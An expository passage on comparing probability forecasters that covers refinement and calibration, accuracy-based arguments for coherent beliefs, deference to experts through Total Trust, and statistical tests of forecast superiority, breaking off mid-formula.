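A is the better forecaster for every user because anyone who receives A's forecasts could garble them and then act as B's clients do. The best use of A's forecasts is therefore at least as good as the best use of B's. Since A is calibrated, the best use of A's forecasts is to take them at face value, so A's expected loss is at least as low as B's under every proper scoring rule. According to DeGroot, someone who can consult only one of the two, at the same price, will prefer A whatever the decision.

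The rows of the table show another way to reach the same conclusion. On the nights when B says 0.3, A says 0.1 three times as often as 0.9, so A's forecasts average 0.3. When B says 0.7, A's forecasts average 0.7. A's forecasts are B's forecasts spread further out around the same values. This makes A's forecasts greater in the convex order, which means that the average of any convex function is at least as high for A's forecasts as for B's. The average square, for example, is 0.41 for A and 0.29 for B. A calibrated forecaster's expected loss is the average of the concave curve H over the forecasts, so more spread means a lower loss. The Brier loss is 0.09 for A and 0.21 for B.

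Dominance also implies garbling, though this is less obvious. If A does at least as well as B under every proper rule, the average of any convex function of the forecast is at least as high for A as for B, because every such function gives a proper rule. Theorems by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, by David Blackwell and by Volker Strassen then guarantee that a table like the one above exists, in which A's forecasts average to B's forecast in each row. Reading that table by columns gives the noise. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* proves that dominance and the convex order also coincide for calibrated forecasts of the mean of any quantity, not just a yes-or-no event.

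Economists use the same relation to compare investments, but with the opposite preference. If the forecasts were payoffs, every risk-averse investor would choose B's, because they have the same mean as A's and less spread. In finance terms, B's distribution second-order stochastically dominates A's. Spread is desirable in calibrated forecasts because it can only come from information.

This version of the condition is easy to check. A forecaster's average shortfall at t is the average amount by which their statements fall below t, counting zero when they don't. A is at least as refined as B if A's average shortfall is at least as large as B's at every t, and DeGroot and Fienberg show that it is enough to check the values of t that the forecasters may state. In the example, at t = 0.3 the average shortfall is 0.1 for A and 0 for B, at t = 0.7 it is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, and at t = 0.9 it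 is 0.4 for both. This check is equivalent to comparing Murphy diagrams, because for calibrated forecasters a larger average shortfall at t means a smaller threshold loss at t. As a shortcut, A is at least as refined as B if B uses every number strictly between 0 and 1 at least as often as A does.

Blackwell's theory, from the early 1950s, concerned experiments. One experiment is sufficient for another if a single noisy channel turns its results into the other's, whichever hypothesis is true. For forecasts, the hypotheses are "frost" and "no frost". On the 40 frosty nights, A says 0.9 on 36 and B says 0.7 on 28. On the 40 other nights, A says 0.9 on 4 and B says 0.7 on 12. The telephone line turns A's 36 forecasts of 0.9 into B's 28 forecasts of 0.7 on the frosty nights, and A's 4 into B's 12 on the others, so A is sufficient for B. For calibrated forecasters, sufficiency is the same as refinement,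 but sufficiency also applies to uncalibrated ones. If A swapped his forecasts, saying 0.9 when he meant 0.1 and 0.1 when he meant 0.9, he would still be sufficient for B, but anyone who took his forecasts literally would be misled.

The same counts determine the ROC curve, which plots the share of events a user catches against the share of non-events that set off a false alarm, as the user's threshold falls. The area under this curve is the AUC. Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, cite a proof that one calibrated forecast dominates another in ROC curves exactly when it dominates in Murphy diagrams. They warn that pooling can hide dominance. In one example, they compare a conventional weather forecast with two AI forecasts at two locations, using precision–recall curves, which always give the same dominance ordering as ROC curves.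 The ranking is the same at both locations, but some ways of merging the two locations produce curves that cross.

For events with three or more outcomes, DeGroot and Fienberg apply the noise to the whole list of probabilities. A forecaster who is more refined about which range tomorrow's temperature will fall in is then at least as refined about every coarser question, such as whether the temperature will exceed 20 degrees. They could not find conditions on the coarser questions that would guarantee that the forecaster is more refined about the full set of outcomes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) connects refinement and sufficiency for such events to the two parts of a proper score.

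### The least and most refined forecasters

A forecaster who always announces the event's overall frequency, or base rate, is the least refined of all calibrated forecasters. We can garble anyone else's forecasts into hers by ignoring them and announcing the base rate. The most refined forecaster says only 0 or 1 and is always right. Given his forecasts, we could imitate any calibrated forecaster. To imitate B, we would say 0.7 on seven tenths of frosty nights and three tenths of frostless nights, and 0.3 on the rest.

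Rounding complicates the lower extreme slightly. DeGroot notes that American television forecasters give the chance of rain to one decimal place, so if it rains on 44 per cent of days, they cannot announce the base rate. The least refined calibrated forecaster then says 0.4 on 60 per cent of days and 0.5 on the rest. She must know a little about the weather, because it has to rain more often on the days when she says 0.5.

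### More information and different information

Holzmann and Eulert's result implies that A is at least as refined as B if A knows everything B knows and both make ideal use of what they know. B can't distinguish some cases that A can, so B's forecast is the average of A's forecasts in those cases, which is the row condition. Without the barometer, for example, the forecast of 0.5 is the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Often A and B are the same forecaster at different times. If she uses her information correctly, the forecast she makes on Thursday for Friday dominates the one she made on Monday.

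Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, concludes that refinement reflects the data and not the forecaster's skill, since two calibrated forecasters with the same data must give the same forecasts. This follows only if different data always lead to different forecasts, which the paper assumes explicitly. Without that assumption, someone who owns a barometer but forecasts 0.5 every day can also be calibrated. That person is less refined than a calibrated neighbour who uses the same instrument, because refinement depends on how much of the information the forecasts reflect.

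One forecaster can also dominate another without knowing what the other knows. In an example from *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, two forecasters, A and B, predict the sum of four independent terms, all with the same distribution and mean zero. A knows only the first two terms and forecasts their sum, while B knows only the third and forecasts that. A dominates B under every loss consistent for the mean, even though A doesn't know the third term.

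A dominates B because, for calibrated forecasters, dominance depends only on how often each forecaster gives each number, not on when. B's forecasts have the same distribution as those of an imaginary forecaster who knows only the first term. A knows everything this imaginary forecaster knows, so A dominates the imaginary forecaster and therefore B. If each term has variance 1, the expected squared error is 2 for A and 3 for B. The terms may have any distribution.

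### Forecasters that the order cannot rank

Refinement leaves many pairs of calibrated forecasters unranked. Suppose frost comes on 40 per cent of nights and two forecasters are both calibrated. The "all-clear" forecaster says 0 on half the nights and 0.8 on the others. The "alarm" forecaster says 1 on a quarter of the nights and 0.2 on the others. Noise cannot turn either forecaster's statements into the other's, because only the alarm forecaster is ever certain of frost and only the all-clear forecaster is ever certain that there will be none.

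Which forecaster is better depends on the user. The fruit grower who pays 1 for heating and loses 5 to frost would have total costs of 50 over a hundred nights with the all-clear forecaster and 100 with the alarm forecaster. If heating cost 4.5, his total would be 200 with the all-clear forecaster, because he would never heat, and 187.5 with the alarm forecaster.

Any strictly proper scoring rule ranks all calibrated forecasters by expected loss, and DeGroot shows that a more refined forecaster always has strictly lower expected loss than a less refined one. Two rules can therefore disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters is better only when neither is more refined than the other, as happens with b and c in the ten-day example from Foster and Hart.

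### Combining two forecasters

When neither of two calibrated forecasters is more refined than the other, one way to combine them is to toss a coin each night to choose whose forecast to repeat. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the combined forecaster is calibrated but can't be more refined than both. Under any scoring rule, its expected loss is the average of the two forecasters' expected losses, so it is never lower than the better one's.

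Another way is to average the two forecasts, but this can destroy calibration. They show this by averaging the perfect forecaster's forecasts with those of the one who always gives the base rate. If the base rate is 0.4, the average is 0.7 before every frost and 0.2 before every night without one.

In fact, averaging two calibrated forecasters always destroys calibration unless they always agree. Let f and g be the forecasts and m their average. Because f is calibrated, the expected value of y·f equals that of f², and the same holds for g. The expected value of y·m is therefore half the expected value of f² + g². If m were calibrated, this would also equal the expected value of m². But

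m² = (f² + g²)/2 − (f − g)²/4,

so the two can be equal only if f and g never differ. The average is too timid: outcomes move, on average, by more than one point for each point that it moves.

Averaging still helps, because the Brier loss of m is lower than the mean of the two forecasters' losses by a quarter of their average squared disagreement. In the four-term example, where A's loss is 2 and B's is 3, the average of their forecasts has a loss of 1.75. But the right way to combine these forecasts is to add them, which gives the true conditional mean and a loss of 1. So B's forecast is useful to someone who already has A's, even though A dominates B.

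DeGroot gives a more extreme example, in which two experts each say only 1/4 or 3/4. In sixteen typical cases, both say 1/4 once, both say 3/4 nine times, and they disagree six times, three times each way. The event happens exactly when they agree. Each expert is calibrated, because the event happens in one of the four cases in which that expert says 1/4 and in nine of the twelve in which that expert says 3/4. Each has a Brier loss of 0.1875, and averaging their forecasts reduces the loss only to 0.164. Someone who had learned what each combination of forecasts means would make no errors.

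Whether forecaster B is worth consulting in addition to A thus depends on how their forecasts are related, and refinement ignores this relationship. According to DeGroot and Fienberg, B adds nothing to A only if, among cases where A gives a particular forecast, the event's frequency is the same whatever B forecasts. When A is calibrated, this is the condition Foster and Hart require for complete calibeating.

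### Lorenz curves that cross once

Another test of refinement uses Lorenz curves, which show what share of the sum of all forecasts comes from the lowest ones. The curve is lower when the forecasts vary more. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another exactly when her curve is never above the other's.

The Lorenz curves of the all-clear and alarm forecasters cross. The lowest half of the forecasts makes up none of the all-clear forecaster's total and 25 per cent of the alarm forecaster's. The lowest three quarters make up 50 per cent of the all-clear forecaster's total and 37.5 per cent of the alarm forecaster's. Delong and Wüthrich say that curves that do not cross are very rare in practice. They prove that the Lorenz curves of two calibrated predictors cross exactly as often as their Murphy curves, and that predictors whose curves cross only once can still be ranked for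 many losses.

Their theorem applies to losses whose weight either never rises or never falls as the threshold increases. Suppose one predictor is better at low thresholds and the other at high ones. If the first has the larger variance, it has the lower loss under every loss whose weight never rises. If the second has the larger variance, it does better under every loss whose weight never falls. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so it meets both conditions, and between calibrated predictors the one with the larger variance has the lower squared error.

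The all-clear forecaster is better at thresholds below 0.6, and the alarm forecaster is better at those above. Their forecasts have variances of 0.16 and 0.12 respectively, so the all-clear forecaster has the lower Brier loss, 0.08 against 0.12. He also wins under any rule whose weight falls as the threshold rises. Compared with a flat rule that has the same weight at 0.6, such a rule gives more weight to the thresholds where he is better and less to those where he is worse. The alarm forecaster can win if the weight rises with the threshold, as he does when it is proportional to θ².

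The variance decides the ranking here, not the Gini index. Delong and Wüthrich give an example of two calibrated predictors of a cost, both with mean 10, whose Lorenz curves cross once. The first has a variance of 335 and a Gini index of 0.21, and the second has a variance of 43 and a Gini index of 0.26. The second ranks higher by the Gini index, but the first does better under squared error and every other loss whose weight rises with the threshold θ. In simulations, the first also does better with weights of 1/θ and 1/θ², which the theorem does not cover, but it does worse when the weight falls more steeply.

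For yes-or-no events, the theorem applies to fewer of the familiar rules. It covers the Brier loss and rules that emphasise one end of the scale, such as those for users who fear misses much more than false alarms. It does not cover the logarithmic rule, whose weight falls until 0.5 and then rises, or the spherical rule, whose weight rises until 0.5 and then falls. It also does not rank b and c from the ten-day example, because their curves cross twice.

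## Judging a forecaster before the outcome is known

The comparisons so far depend on how often an event follows each forecast, but we can find fault with some forecasts before we know that. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. Her total Brier loss on the two forecasts is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given a total of 0.50 in either case, so she could have known they were better without knowing anything about the weather.

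Her forecasts are incoherent, which means that no probability distribution agrees with all of them. Incoherence can be harder to spot than this. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider two events of which the first can't happen without the second, such as frost tomorrow and frost this week. Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.55 are incoherent, because frost tomorrow can't be more likely than frost this week. Here is their total Brier loss beside that of two coherent pairs:

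| What happens | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost tomorrow | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| Frost only later in the week | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| No frost | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent pairs beat the incoherent one in every row, but neither beats the other in every row. Predd and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when each forecast is scored by a continuous, strictly proper rule and the losses are added up. For every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total loss in every possible outcome. Any change to a coherent set raises its total loss in at least one outcome, so no other set can beat it in all of them. The theorem still holds if each event has its own scoring rule.

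The geometry is simplest for the two forecasts about rain, which form a point in a square, with the probability of rain measured across and the probability of no rain upwards. Only two corners represent possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts lie on the line between them, since each is a weighted average of those corners. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome. A perpendicular from (0.6, 0.6) meets the line at (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to both corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each corner falls by the squared length of the perpendicular, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

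With more events, the square becomes a higher-dimensional cube, and the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of the corners that represent possible outcomes. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent point brings it closer to each of those corners. In the frost example, the nearest point is (0.75, 0.75), and the loss falls by at least 0.08 in each row. For other proper rules, the rule's divergence replaces squared distance. The nearest point may then differ, but the loss still falls in every outcome.

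There is a simpler reason why no rival beats a coherent set of forecasts in this way. If a rival never did worse, someone who believed the coherent probabilities would expect it to do at least as well as her own forecasts, which strict propriety rules out.

Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, shows that a rule may score a person's whole set of probabilities at once instead of adding up losses from separate events. The result holds if there are finitely many possible states of the world, the rule is strictly proper, and the losses vary continuously over the coherent forecasts.

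Coherence is still a weak requirement. Someone who gives rain 0.9 and no rain 0.2 is incoherent, but if it rains she loses only 0.05, while a coherent forecaster who said 0.5 and 0.5 loses 0.50. The theorem guarantees that she could have done better, but a particular coherent forecaster may still do worse than her.

### Which coherent forecast, and by which rule?

Philosophers have used results of this kind to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces the original version to James Joyce in 1998. Joyce wanted an argument that mentioned only accuracy, whereas an older argument appeals to betting. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for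 one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would then spend $1.20 and get back a dollar whether or not it rained.

The coherent forecast that beats an incoherent one may differ from one scoring rule to another, a difficulty Levinstein credits to Aaron Bronfman and Richard Pettigrew. Under the Brier loss, a coherent forecaster is sure to beat forecasts of 0.9 for rain and 0.3 for no rain if she gives rain a probability between about 0.776 and 0.806. Under the logarithmic rule, the range is about 0.794 to 0.827. A probability of 0.80 is therefore sure to beat them under both rules, but 0.78 is sure to do so only under the Brier loss.

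No single coherent forecast is sure to beat the original pair under every proper rule. Suppose a rule puts nearly all its weight on thresholds close to 0.75 and, to treat rain and no rain alike, close to 0.25. A coherent forecast of rain well above 0.75 then scores worse than the original pair if it stays dry, and one well below 0.75 scores worse if it rains, so only forecasts close to 0.75 are sure to do better. If the weight is near 0.85 and 0.15 instead, a forecast must be close to 0.85 to be sure of doing better. A person who hasn't settled on a rule can therefore object that any proposed replacement might turn out less accurate than her current pair under some proper rule.

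Some philosophers reply that people may choose a rule to reflect what they value in their beliefs, and others that one rule, usually Brier's, is correct for everyone. Levinstein doubts that the objection succeeds, and it seems to prove less than it first appears to. Whichever strictly proper rule a forecaster with an incoherent forecast chooses, she will find a coherent forecast that beats hers under that rule. But she can't find one that is safe to adopt before she has chosen a rule.

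### The charge of circularity

Norton (2017) argues in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* that accuracy alone does not favour probabilities, and that philosophers reach the opposite conclusion by choosing scoring rules that already favour them.

His main evidence comes from changing the exponent in the Brier loss. In a raffle with 28 tickets and one winner, the best equal forecast for every ticket under the usual squared loss is 1/28. If we raise the errors to the fourth power instead, a forecaster who gives each ticket 1/28 has a total loss of 0.86, whichever ticket wins. One who gives each ticket 1/4, so that her probabilities add up to 7, loses only 0.42. With three or more outcomes, 2 is the only exponent for which the undominated forecasts are the coherent ones, and the result fails even at 1.99 or 2.01. Yet under all these losses, a forecaster scores better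 by moving closer to the truth. The same is true of absolute error, and Levinstein points out that when one of three balls will be drawn from an urn, absolute error favours a forecaster who gives each ball zero probability. She loses 1 in total, while a forecaster who gives each ball 1/3 loses 4/3.

The key assumption is therefore strict propriety, which is defined only for probabilities. Under a strictly proper rule, someone whose degrees of belief are probabilities minimizes her expected loss only by reporting them, but this needn't be true of someone whose degrees of belief aren't probabilities. Norton adds that a strictly proper rule encourages incoherent people to misreport. If someone's degrees of belief in rain and no rain are both 0.6, and she uses them as weights to calculate her average loss, it is lowest when she reports 0.5 for each.

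Joyce later defended propriety with examples such as a fair die. If we know the die is fair, the right degree of belief in each face is surely 1/6, so a measure of accuracy shouldn't rule that belief out in advance. The same goes for any other probabilities that might be the known chances. Norton replies that a measure that allows all of these probabilities rules out degrees of belief that aren't probabilities. In the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence, for example, a person who knows nothing about which of several outcomes will occur has a degree of belief of zero in each.

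Norton also thinks that any proof that beliefs must be probabilities has to assume something at least as strong as its conclusion. But that is true of every valid proof, and the assumption may still have support of its own. The fair die example gives some support to propriety when the chances are known, but much less when they aren't, which is where the Dempster–Shafer theory and its rivals disagree with probability theory. Pettigrew's defence also assumed that total inaccuracy is a sum of separate errors, and Norton asks why five errors of 0.1 should count the same as four of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Pruss's theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it still requires strict propriety.

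Proper rules can still be used to compare predictors that already report probabilities. Norton accepts them for that purpose because observed frequencies are coherent. The objection is only to the claim that accuracy shows why beliefs should be probabilities.

### Accuracy as a summary of decisions

Levinstein argues for proper scoring rules on the grounds that forecasts guide decisions. A scoring rule that averages a forecast's losses over the decisions a person expects to face is always proper. Absolute error is not such an average, though it seems a natural measure of distance. The person's circumstances also determine which proper rule to use. A homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance needs to know whether the chance of a fire is 0.01 or 0.0001, but she will make the same choice whether it is one in a million or one in ten million. The logarithmic rule suits her in the first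 case, but in the second it gives too much weight to a difference that doesn't affect her decision.

Different events will usually need different scoring rules, which the theorem of Predd and colleagues allows. Bronfman's problem also disappears once a forecaster has fixed the rules based on the decisions she expects to face, because she then has only one measure for finding a better forecast.

Levinstein assumes that a practically rational person is coherent, because otherwise she would accept bets that are sure to lose money. He then explains why such a person would measure accuracy by a proper rule, and does not claim to derive coherence from accuracy. This avoids Norton's circularity, but it gives up Joyce's aim of an argument that doesn't rely on practical considerations.

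### Deferring to an expert

A forecaster can't expect any particular number to do better than her own probability, but before she hears another person's forecast, she can expect it to do better. Levinstein distinguishes expecting a forecast to do better from expecting to learn something by asking for it. If Alice knows that Bob is always certain of the wrong answer, she should never let him decide for her, but she would gladly ask him, because she could believe the opposite and always be right.

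The simplest account of deference is a principle called Reflection, under which you adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn them. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, explain why it fails when experts are unsure that they are the expert. Suppose a fruit grower knows that one of two forecasters, Ann and Ben, is better informed, and thinks each is equally likely to be that expert. If Ann is the expert, she is 90 per cent sure of it. If Ben is, he is 80 per cent sure. When the grower learns that the expert's opinions are Ann's, he becomes certain that Ann is the expert. But Reflection also requires him to adopt Ann's 10 per cent doubt that she is the expert, which contradicts his certainty. The same conflict arises whenever an expert might have any such doubt.

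A popular repair, New Reflection, has the grower adopt the opinions that Ann would hold if she too learned that she was the expert. This removes the contradiction but is too permissive. Suppose instead that whichever of them is the expert is 80 per cent sure that the other one is. An expert who had to bet at even odds on which of them was the expert would always bet wrong, so the grower would do better to bet at random than to copy the expert. Yet he can still satisfy New Reflection, because it concerns only what the expert would think after learning the answer.

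Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference by decisions. The grower defers to an expert if she shares his goals and, for every decision he might face, he expects to do at least as well by letting her choose based on her opinions as by choosing himself. In the first example, he would let the expert bet on who the expert is, because Ann's 0.9 and Ben's 0.8 are both closer to the truth than his own 0.5.

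They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every number t,

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t,

where E stands for the grower's own expectation. If he learned that she expects at least ten centimetres of rain, he would expect at least ten centimetres too. Applying the condition to −X shows that he must also follow her downwards. Unlike Reflection, it doesn't always require him to match her exact figure.

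One half of the equivalence has a short proof. Suppose that on learning that the forecaster's estimate of X is at least t, the grower would expect X to be only s < t. Suppose also that they must choose between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. She will choose X whenever her estimate is at least t, but in those cases he would prefer the payment, so he wouldn't leave this decision to her.

The condition has to cover all quantities, not only yes-or-no events. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to help find a counterexample with three possible states. A person gives the states probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and would follow the expert across every threshold on every event. But consider a gamble that pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. By the person's probabilities, the gamble loses 0.26 on average, yet the expert would consider it worth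 taking whichever of their possible opinions they held.

Total Trust also limits which experts deserve deference. Suppose one of three forecasters is the expert, and each has the following opinions if she is the one:

| If the expert is | Probability it is the first | Probability it is the second | Probability it is the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The second | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
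| The third | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A gamble pays 5 if the first of three forecasters is the expert, but loses 1 if the second is and 10 if the third is. Only the second forecaster would accept it, since she expects to gain 1/8. The expert would therefore accept the gamble only when it loses 1, so anyone who gives the second forecaster any chance of being the expert should refuse it rather than let the expert decide. If she moved just 1/16 of her probability from the first forecaster to the third, she would refuse the gamble too, and someone who thought all three equally likely to be the expert could totally trust the expert. In general, total trust requires each candidate's opinions to be an average of the other candidates' opinions and what she would think on learning that she was the expert. The person deferring must also hold some average of the candidates' opinions.

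### Trust and expected accuracy

For a yes-or-no event, Total Trust is the same as forecast dominance, judged by the beliefs of the person who defers. Suppose the grower gives frost a probability of p and heats only when the probability exceeds a threshold, θ. If p is below θ, he won't heat on his own, so letting the expert decide makes a difference only when her forecast exceeds θ. Deferring does no harm on average if learning that her forecast exceeds θ would raise his probability to at least θ. If p is above θ, he will heat on his own, so deferring makes a difference only when her forecast is θ or less. It does no harm on average if learning this would lower his probability to θ or less.

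If the grower has Total Trust in her about frost, she passes this test at every threshold. Every proper rule is a mixture of threshold losses, so he expects her to be at least as accurate as he is under every proper rule. Conversely, if he expects this under every proper rule, he has Total Trust in her about frost. In effect, he expects her to dominate a forecaster who always repeats his present probability. Dorst and colleagues prove the corresponding result for estimates of any quantity, using all the losses that are strictly consistent for the mean.

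Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a direct proof for measures that score all of a person's opinions together. These measures treat opinions as sorting gambles into those worth accepting and those worth refusing. Inaccuracy is a weighted total of the losses on gambles wrongly accepted and the gains missed on gambles wrongly refused. A person totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's inaccuracy to be no higher than her own, however the measure weights the gambles.

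The grower can expect the expert to do better than him under one scoring rule and still expect a greater loss if he lets her decide. Suppose his probability of frost is 0.5, and he expects her to say either 0.9 or 0.1 and be on the right side of 0.5 three times in four. Her expected Brier loss is 0.21, and his is 0.25. But suppose heating is worthwhile only when the probability of frost is above 0.8. If she said 0.9, she would heat, although he would believe only 0.75. He expects a loss of 0.125 if he lets her decide and 0.1 if he never heats.

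Dorst and colleagues take this as a reason to allow many measures of accuracy, because expected accuracy explains why we leave decisions to experts only if we allow many measures. Someone who thinks the Brier loss is the only correct measure has to accept that an expert can be more accurate in expectation and still be the wrong person to decide.

### An overconfident expert

An expert may deserve trust without being calibrated. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, describes a forecaster called Alice who gives only four probabilities of rain. In sixty typical days, someone who knows her well expects the following:

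| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's listener has a probability of 0.4 for rain. Alice is overconfident when she says 0.75, since it rains on only 70 per cent of those days. Reflection about rain therefore fails, but Total Trust about rain holds. It rains on 18 of the 24 days when she says 0.75 or more (exactly 75 per cent), on half of the 48 days when she says 0.25 or more, and on a sixth of the 36 days when she says 0.25 or less. Total Trust also holds at the remaining thresholds.

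So the listener should prefer Alice's judgment to his own for any bet on rain if he has to choose before hearing her forecast. Her overconfidence matters when the threshold is 0.72. Over the sixty days, he then loses 6.72 if he never acts, 6.00 if he lets Alice decide, and 5.60 if he hears her forecast and acts only when she is certain. His own forecast of 0.4 has an average Brier loss of 0.240 a day, compared with 0.146 for Alice's forecasts. Replacing her 0.75 with 0.70 would reduce her average loss by less than 0.001.

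Alice is as overconfident as she can be without losing the listener's trust. If it had rained on 13 of the 20 days when she said 0.75, instead of 14, rain would have followed a forecast of 0.75 or more only 71 per cent of the time, and a listener with a threshold of 0.74 would have done better on his own. Underconfidence is less of a problem. Suppose the listener starts at 0.5, and Alice says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one. Her forecasts always lie between his probability and the truth, so he can trust her about rain however underconfident she is.

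Alice's listener can trust her without satisfying Reflection here because he trusts her only about rain. If a bet on rain stands only when Alice says 0.75 and is otherwise cancelled, she would accept it at odds that he would refuse, so he doesn't trust her about every quantity. For an expert who is certain of her own standing, Total Trust on all questions would be the same as Reflection.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) concludes that people can rarely have Total Trust in practice, and looks for weaker conditions for delegating. Delegating a single decision requires much less than Total Trust. Even if Alice were right on only 13 of those 20 days, someone who acts when the chance of rain exceeds 0.2 should still let her decide. Over the sixty days, he would lose 5.0 by following her and 7.4 by acting every day, his best option without her.

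## Telling from a finite record which forecaster is better

The forecaster with the lower average loss on a finite record may not be the better one, because that average is only an estimate of the expected loss, and luck can easily hide a real difference in skill. Suppose each event in a long series has a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. Clara forecasts 0.7 every time and Dan forecasts 0.6. When the event happens, Clara's Brier loss is 0.09 and Dan's is 0.16, so hers is lower by 0.07. When it doesn't, her loss is 0.49 and his is 0.36, so hers is higher by 0.13. Her expected advantage per event is therefore 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01. The standard deviation of her advantage on a single event is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092, which is about nine times as large.

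Over n questions, the standard error of Clara's average lead over Dan is 0.092/√n. Her expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 questions. Dan is ahead whenever the event has happened less than 65 per cent of the time, and the chance of that is still 22 per cent after 50 questions.

If one forecaster gives the true probability p and the other says q, the first forecaster's expected lead reaches two standard errors after 16p(1 − p)/(p − q)² questions. If Dan had said 0.65, this would take about 1,340 questions. These numbers are optimistic, because after 340 questions Clara's observed lead has only about an even chance of exceeding two standard errors. She needs about 680 questions to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

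The questions must also be independent. Infection rates in ten countries, for example, may all depend on how one virus behaves. If 340 questions came in groups of ten, and the questions in each group always had the same answer, they would provide only as much evidence as 34 independent questions.

A lead in a real tournament can therefore be very weak evidence that the leader is the better forecaster. In the summer of 2026, ten professional forecasters at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 93 per cent of the time. The professionals' 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025, by contrast, was statistically significant.

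### Four tests and the questions they answer

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the best-known test for comparing forecasts in 1995. It takes the difference between the two forecasters' losses on each question, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error. If the forecasters have the same expected loss, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 is evidence that their expected losses differ.

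The standard error is harder to estimate when the differences are correlated over time. Suppose each day's difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, 0.25 with the day after that, and so on. The variance of the average is then three times what it would be for independent days, and Clara needs about 1,000 questions instead of 340. The test also assumes that the differences are stationary, meaning their average, spread and correlations don't change over time, and that the record is long enough for the normal approximation to work.

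In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White introduced a test of whether anything known in advance could have predicted which forecaster would do better. Suppose one forecaster's expected loss is lower by 0.02 in winter and the other's is lower by 0.02 in summer. The average difference over whole years is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano test has no difference to detect. Giacomini and White's test can detect the pattern by multiplying the winter differences by 1 and the summer differences by −1 before averaging them, so that they don't cancel. Someone who knows the pattern can use the first forecaster in winter and the second in summer.

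This test doesn't require stationarity, but Choe and Ramdas point out that it restricts forecasters to methods that learn from a fixed number of recent observations, and that it needs events far apart in time to be nearly independent. Its null hypothesis also requires the two expected losses to be equal on every occasion. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, cite an argument that this is practically never true in realistic settings.

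Both tests also require the analyst to fix the length of the record in advance. Testing repeatedly as forecasts arrive, and stopping as soon as the result is significant, produces too many false positives. Henzi and Ziegel simulated two forecasters with equal expected Brier losses over 600 days. A t-test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time did so 12 per cent of the time when the analyst could also stop at days 150, 300 and 450.

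Turning the test into a series of bets avoids this problem. Suppose someone claims that Dan is at least as good as Clara under the Brier loss. When Dan says 0.6 and Clara says 0.7, the claim is true exactly if the event's probability is 0.65 or less. A sceptic can therefore bet on the event at odds that would be fair if its probability were 0.65. If the sceptic thinks the probability is 0.7, her wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake that multiplies it by 0.7/0.65 = 1.077 if the event happens and by 0.3/0.35 = 0.857 if it doesn't.

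If the claim is true on every question, none of these bets is favourable, so the sceptic cannot expect to make money however she varies her stakes. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the chance of her wealth ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check her wealth as often as she likes, stop if it reaches that level, and reject the claim at the 5 per cent level of significance. Her wealth divided by its starting value is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

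This freedom makes the test less powerful. Against Dan, the sceptic needs about 530 questions on average to multiply her wealth by 20, even with the best stakes. A conventional one-sided test of fixed length has a 50% chance of detecting the same difference with about 230 questions.

Rejecting the claim that Dan is at least as good on every question also shows only that he is worse on at least one, not that he is worse overall. Choe and Ramdas imagine a forecaster who does slightly better than a rival every seventh day and much worse on the other days. A powerful test would reject the hypothesis that the rival is always at least as good, although the rival is better overall. Henzi and Ziegel recommend their test mainly for checking whether a new method ever improves on an established one.

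Choe and Ramdas estimate the average expected difference up to the present instead. Their result is a confidence sequence, a range for that average which they update after every question. With 95 per cent probability, every range in the sequence contains the true value for its date. If the differences in loss always lie between −1 and 1, the simplest version after t questions is the observed average plus or minus

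√((t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(0.05²ρ))) / t,

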